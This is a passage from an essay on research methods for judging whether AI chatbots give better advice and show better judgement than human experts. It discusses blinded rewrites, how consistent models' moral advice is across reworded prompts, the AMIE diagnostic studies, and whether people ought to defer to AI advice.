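Researchers can reduce the problem by having experts list the claims, recommendations and degrees of certainty in each answer before and after the rewrite, without knowing which version is which. They should also rewrite all four versions, so that any clumsiness the rewriting introduces isn't limited to the two new combinations, as it is in the simplest design. A model could paraphrase the two originals, keeping the AI's answer in the AI's own style and putting the expert's answer in a plain style.

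Style can't always be separated from substance. In a message of condolence, the choice of words is most of what the writer has to offer, so a "plain" version may be a worse message. The design works best for answers whose recommendations can be listed.

### From a good answer to good judgement

Even if raters are right that the AI's answer is better, that doesn't show that the AI has better judgement. Judgement means getting things right across many cases, including unusual ones, and one answer is a small sample of that.

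Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* cites a 2023 study in which language models gave inconsistent and sometimes contradictory moral advice across prompts. A rater who reads a single answer can't see this. Suppose an adviser contradicts itself on 20% of dilemmas when someone rewords the question without changing the facts. If each dilemma has one right answer, the adviser can be right at most half the time on those dilemmas, and so at most 90% of the time overall. Each of its answers might still be well argued and beat a columnist's. Newer models may be more consistent, and the column studies didn't test Appiah's consistency either, but a preference vote wouldn't show which adviser was more consistent.

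Someone with good judgement can also give a poor answer. The same article describes experiments with a word search game in which people advised by the top scorers did no better than those advised by low scorers. Skilled players don't always know what makes them good, so they can't always explain it to others. Similarly, a physician could lose a blinded comparison and still be the better diagnostician.

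Experts use much of their judgement to find out what the problem is. GDPval gives the model all the context it needs in one prompt, and Patwardhan and colleagues report that models do worse when some of it is missing. Most of the medical comparisons also did not allow follow-up questions, although Bean and colleagues' experiment showed that a lot can go wrong when a chatbot has to get the facts from an ordinary person.

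The AMIE studies are better evidence of judgement because they tested both interviewing and diagnosis over many cases. AMIE's greater accuracy in the simulations supports a claim about its diagnostic judgement, regardless of what anyone thought of its manner. So answers can be evidence of judgement when they are numerous, varied and have been checked. That evidence doesn't apply to moral advice, or to chatbots without AMIE's training.

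Experts are also responsible for what happens after they give advice. A doctor may see the patient again, learn that the treatment failed and change it, and can face consequences for negligence. Dealing with the consequences is one of the ways people improve their judgement, though responsibility is arguably not part of judgement itself, since a thermometer can be accurate without it. A study that ends when the rater chooses an answer can't show whether an adviser would notice a mistake and correct it.

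Better judgement wouldn't automatically justify deference either. *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts* argues from autonomy and democracy that philosophers shouldn't want other people to defer to them. Schuster and Kilov similarly distinguish reasons to think a decision is correct from reasons to accept it as legitimate, as voters accept the result when their side loses an election. A person could therefore believe that a chatbot gives better moral advice than most columnists, use it to find considerations they had missed, and still have good reason to decide for themselves.
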